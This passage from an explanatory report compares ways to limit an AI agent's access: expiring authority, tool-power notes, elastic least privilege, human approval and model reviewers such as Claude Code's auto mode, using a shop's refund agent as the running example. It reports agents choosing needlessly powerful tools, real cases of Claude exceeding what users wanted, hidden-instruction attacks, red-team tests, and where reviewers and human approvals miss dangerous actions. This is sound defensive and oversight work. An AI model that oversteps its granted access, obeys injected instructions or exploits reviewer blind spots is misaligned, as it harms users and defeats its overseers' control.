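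A gateway can also take account of whether the agent is still reliable. Shajari proposed in November 2026 that the company record which evidence supports each part of an agent's authority, and that the system reduce that authority when the evidence expires or no longer applies.

Suppose the shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $200 on its own because it passed 1,000 test complaints, and then the vendor changes the underlying model. The test results apply only to the old model, so the system limits the agent to drafting refunds and raises a version number, which Shajari calls the *authority epoch*, from 41 to 42. If a refund authorised under number 41 is still in the payment queue, the gateway rejects it because its number is out of date. The agent regains its authority after the new model passes the tests, but it can never have more than the shop's owner originally allowed.

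Evidence from testing can stop applying even if the agent stays the same. Shajari's example is a trading agent that is tested in calm markets and then used during a severe disruption. For the shop, the disruption could be a product recall that brings in hundreds of complaints unlike any in the test.

Shajari tested the design in controlled scenarios with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored the agent's authority and rejected outdated orders. These results are evidence that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses in a real business. The company has to decide what authority each test justifies, and every change of model may stop useful work until someone repeats the tests.

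### Showing the agent how much power each tool carries

Suppose the refund agent has two tools, one that refunds the order on the ticket and one that adjusts any customer's balance. The shop could add a note to each tool's description rating its power out of 10, with 3 for the first and 9 for the second. If the first tool returned a temporary error, an agent that took the notes into account would try it again before using the more powerful one. The notes are only information, so the order system would still accept either choice.

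Parkinson and colleagues added such notes to the 544 scenarios. The table shows how often models from five developers used a needlessly powerful tool at any point.

| Model | No guidance | Notes | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
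| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The notes look more effective than this on the benchmark's own measure, where they halved Qwen3.5's rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. But that measure doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though repeating an ordinary call would have worked. The notes alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Adding the instruction to retry did more to prevent it.

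Cost notes reduced the use of powerful tools, but notes of the same length about response times did not. On two small models, cost notes still worked when 30% of the costs were random.

With both notes and instruction, Qwen3.5 finished 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. The share it finished with or without one fell from 96.0% to 90.4%. Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9%, mainly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That counts as failure on the benchmark, but a shop might prefer an error report to a refund through the wrong system. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the ones tested.

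Developers can also train models to prefer ordinary tools over powerful ones. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early use of powerful ones. After training, Qwen3-8B still made the wrong choice in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

To turn such information into a limit, Parkinson and colleagues proposed *elastic least privilege* in October 2026. An agent starts with a small amount of access and borrows more for a limited time. Borrowed access uses up a budget, which refills slowly, and the agent loses all of it if the budget reaches zero. The charge is:

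cost per minute = risk multiplier × sum of (weight × repeat factor)

The sum covers every permission the agent has borrowed. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The repeat factor starts at 1 and rises if the agent has recently made many requests. The risk multiplier rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change or send something outside. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the combination already present, so it is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third. Returning a permission doesn't reset the multiplier, because the agent may remember what it read.

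In a simulation with illustrative values, a coding agent has to repair a public project. It reads code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access for another six minutes, which raises the rate to 14. This uses 93 units of its budget, while holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect and publish its user's private projects, it can open only eight before reaching the budget limit, and a ban on combining certain permissions prevents it from publishing any. Nobody has yet tested the full system. Limiting the amount and duration of access also gives little protection against small, fast leaks, such as the release of a single address in one second.

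The refund agent's ordinary work includes all three elements of the forbidden combination, because it reads a stranger's complaint, opens a customer's order and sends money. The shop would have to keep approving exceptions or divide the job. One agent could read the complaint and fill in a form with the type of fault, and a fixed program could check the form. A second agent, which never saw the complaint, could then issue the refund.

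### Approval by a person

With an approval step, the agent prepares the $60 refund and the order system holds it. A clerk looks at the order, the amount and the customer's photograph, then confirms or refuses the refund. This protects the shop only if the clerk reviews these carefully.

The best public data on how often users approve an agent's requests come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which asks its user before it runs many commands. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August. A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

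Other figures show more clearly that people tire of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some time switched them off or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

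Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers overall caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working on an invented project and had nothing of their own to lose, so the owner of a live database might well do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who read least.

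Frequent approval requests weaken a reviewer's attention because careful reading rarely uncovers a danger. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each properly takes 30 seconds, he spends more than eight hours reading for every dangerous request he finds. The hundreds of harmless requests also give him reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. A better agent weakens his attention further, as in Athey and colleagues' model of employees who become inattentive.

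People seem to review decisions more carefully when there are fewer, larger ones. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many may have rejected a plan because they disliked its design rather than because it was dangerous, but they must have considered the plan. That supports the shop's decision to have a clerk check only refunds above $200. At three minutes each, checking all 12 daily refunds would take about 219 hours a year, while checking one a day takes about 18.

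### Approval by a second model

A second AI model can review requests without getting bored. Claude Code's *auto mode* allows harmless actions, such as reading files, without review. For riskier actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons through the request step by step before making a final decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

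The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot sway the reviewer toward approving a bad action, and an instruction hidden in a web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. In the shop, this would keep the refund agent's summaries from influencing the reviewer. However, a reviewer that saw only the ticket number and the proposed refund could not judge whether the kettle was broken, though it could catch a payment on the wrong order.

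In results Anthropic published in March, the two-stage review blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

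In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant by their own requests, so they still have an advantage over the reviewer in such cases if they read the prompt.

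A person seems to have little advantage over auto mode when the command is plainly dangerous. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring both the model and the tester to approve a command would have stopped only six more.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

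Outside testers have also attacked the system at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses, and Anthropic then reduced them, cutting the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried 720 attacks that used hidden instructions, and none succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without a reviewer, so the models provided nearly all the protection in that test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

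### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from different tests, so they give a sense of scale rather than a ranking.

| Method | Work blocked | Delay | Human time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task credential | 11% to 21% of Noyan's tasks lacked a permission, depending on the model | Probably about a second or less | Handling tasks that lack a permission | Misuse within the task, and old credentials |
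| Policy check | 6% to 31% of tasks in three departments when rules applied too early | Very short for fixed rules | Writing and updating rules | Harm that no rule covers |
| Notes on tools | With the instruction, Qwen3.5 finished 5.6 points fewer scenarios | Extra attempts after errors | Labelling every tool | The agent can ignore them |
| Human approval | Claude Code users refused 3% of requests | Until somebody answers | Every request | Testers accepted 86% of dangerous commands |
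| Approval by a model | 0.4% of ordinary actions | Usually small | Requests it keeps refusing | It missed 17% of 52 real cases |

The shop should use a credential and a gateway for every refund, because its rules are simple and a program can check them exactly. They also reduce the loss from mistaken approvals. If the clerk confirms a bad refund without looking, the credential still limits the payment to the price of that order. The shop has little use for notes on tools once the agent has only the few tools it needs. A reviewing model would be more useful for the agent's messages, since a fixed rule cannot reliably recognise bad safety advice.

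### Which costs have fallen?

A program that sets permissions for each task can greatly reduce the staff time in *c*, the yearly cost of narrowing access. If a clerk had to open access by hand for each of the shop's 7,200 complaints a year, at three minutes each, the work would take 360 hours. The program can instead issue credentials automatically as each ticket opens.

Suppose this kind of staff work makes up $18,000 of the shop's $40,000 cost of narrowing, and the issuer replaces it for $3,000 a year. Then *c* falls to $25,000. A shop that pays only a tenth of its customers' losses saves $28,000 by narrowing the agent's access, so it would now do so, though it would not have at $40,000.

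Mistakes by the program can reverse that result. If it wrongly withheld a permission from 11% of complaints, staff would deal with 792 cases a year. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, that would add $6,600 and raise *c* to $31,600, so the shop would go back to the wide grant. A fixed rule that reads the order number would avoid most of these mistakes, which is why automation helps most where the work is repetitive.

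Varied work also requires training examples. Training Noyan's model took about 14 minutes, but it required 500 labelled tasks. At six minutes each, labelling that many would take the shop's staff 50 hours and cost $5,000 at the same rate. They might have to redo some of the labelling when the rules changed.

Other costs have hardly fallen. If the order system has only one refund permission, someone still has to build a narrower one or put a gateway in front of it. Staff must also find old tokens, rule on exceptions and decide what the agent should be able to do. Parkinson and colleagues note that an issuer can account only for the access it has issued, so any forgotten way into the order system weakens the limit.

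None of these experiments measured how much useful work such limits block in a company's live business systems. Noyan's company and Yang's tools were invented, Shajari's broker was simulated, and Anthropic's data from real use concern programming. The shop can measure this for itself by running the new rules for a month in what Noyan calls *observe-only* mode, which records the actions the rules would refuse but lets them through. If the shop bears every loss, a month's delay in narrowing access adds about $8,300 in expected losses. It should therefore enforce the daily cap and remove the power to pay suppliers at once, and use observe-only mode just for the limits that might block useful work.
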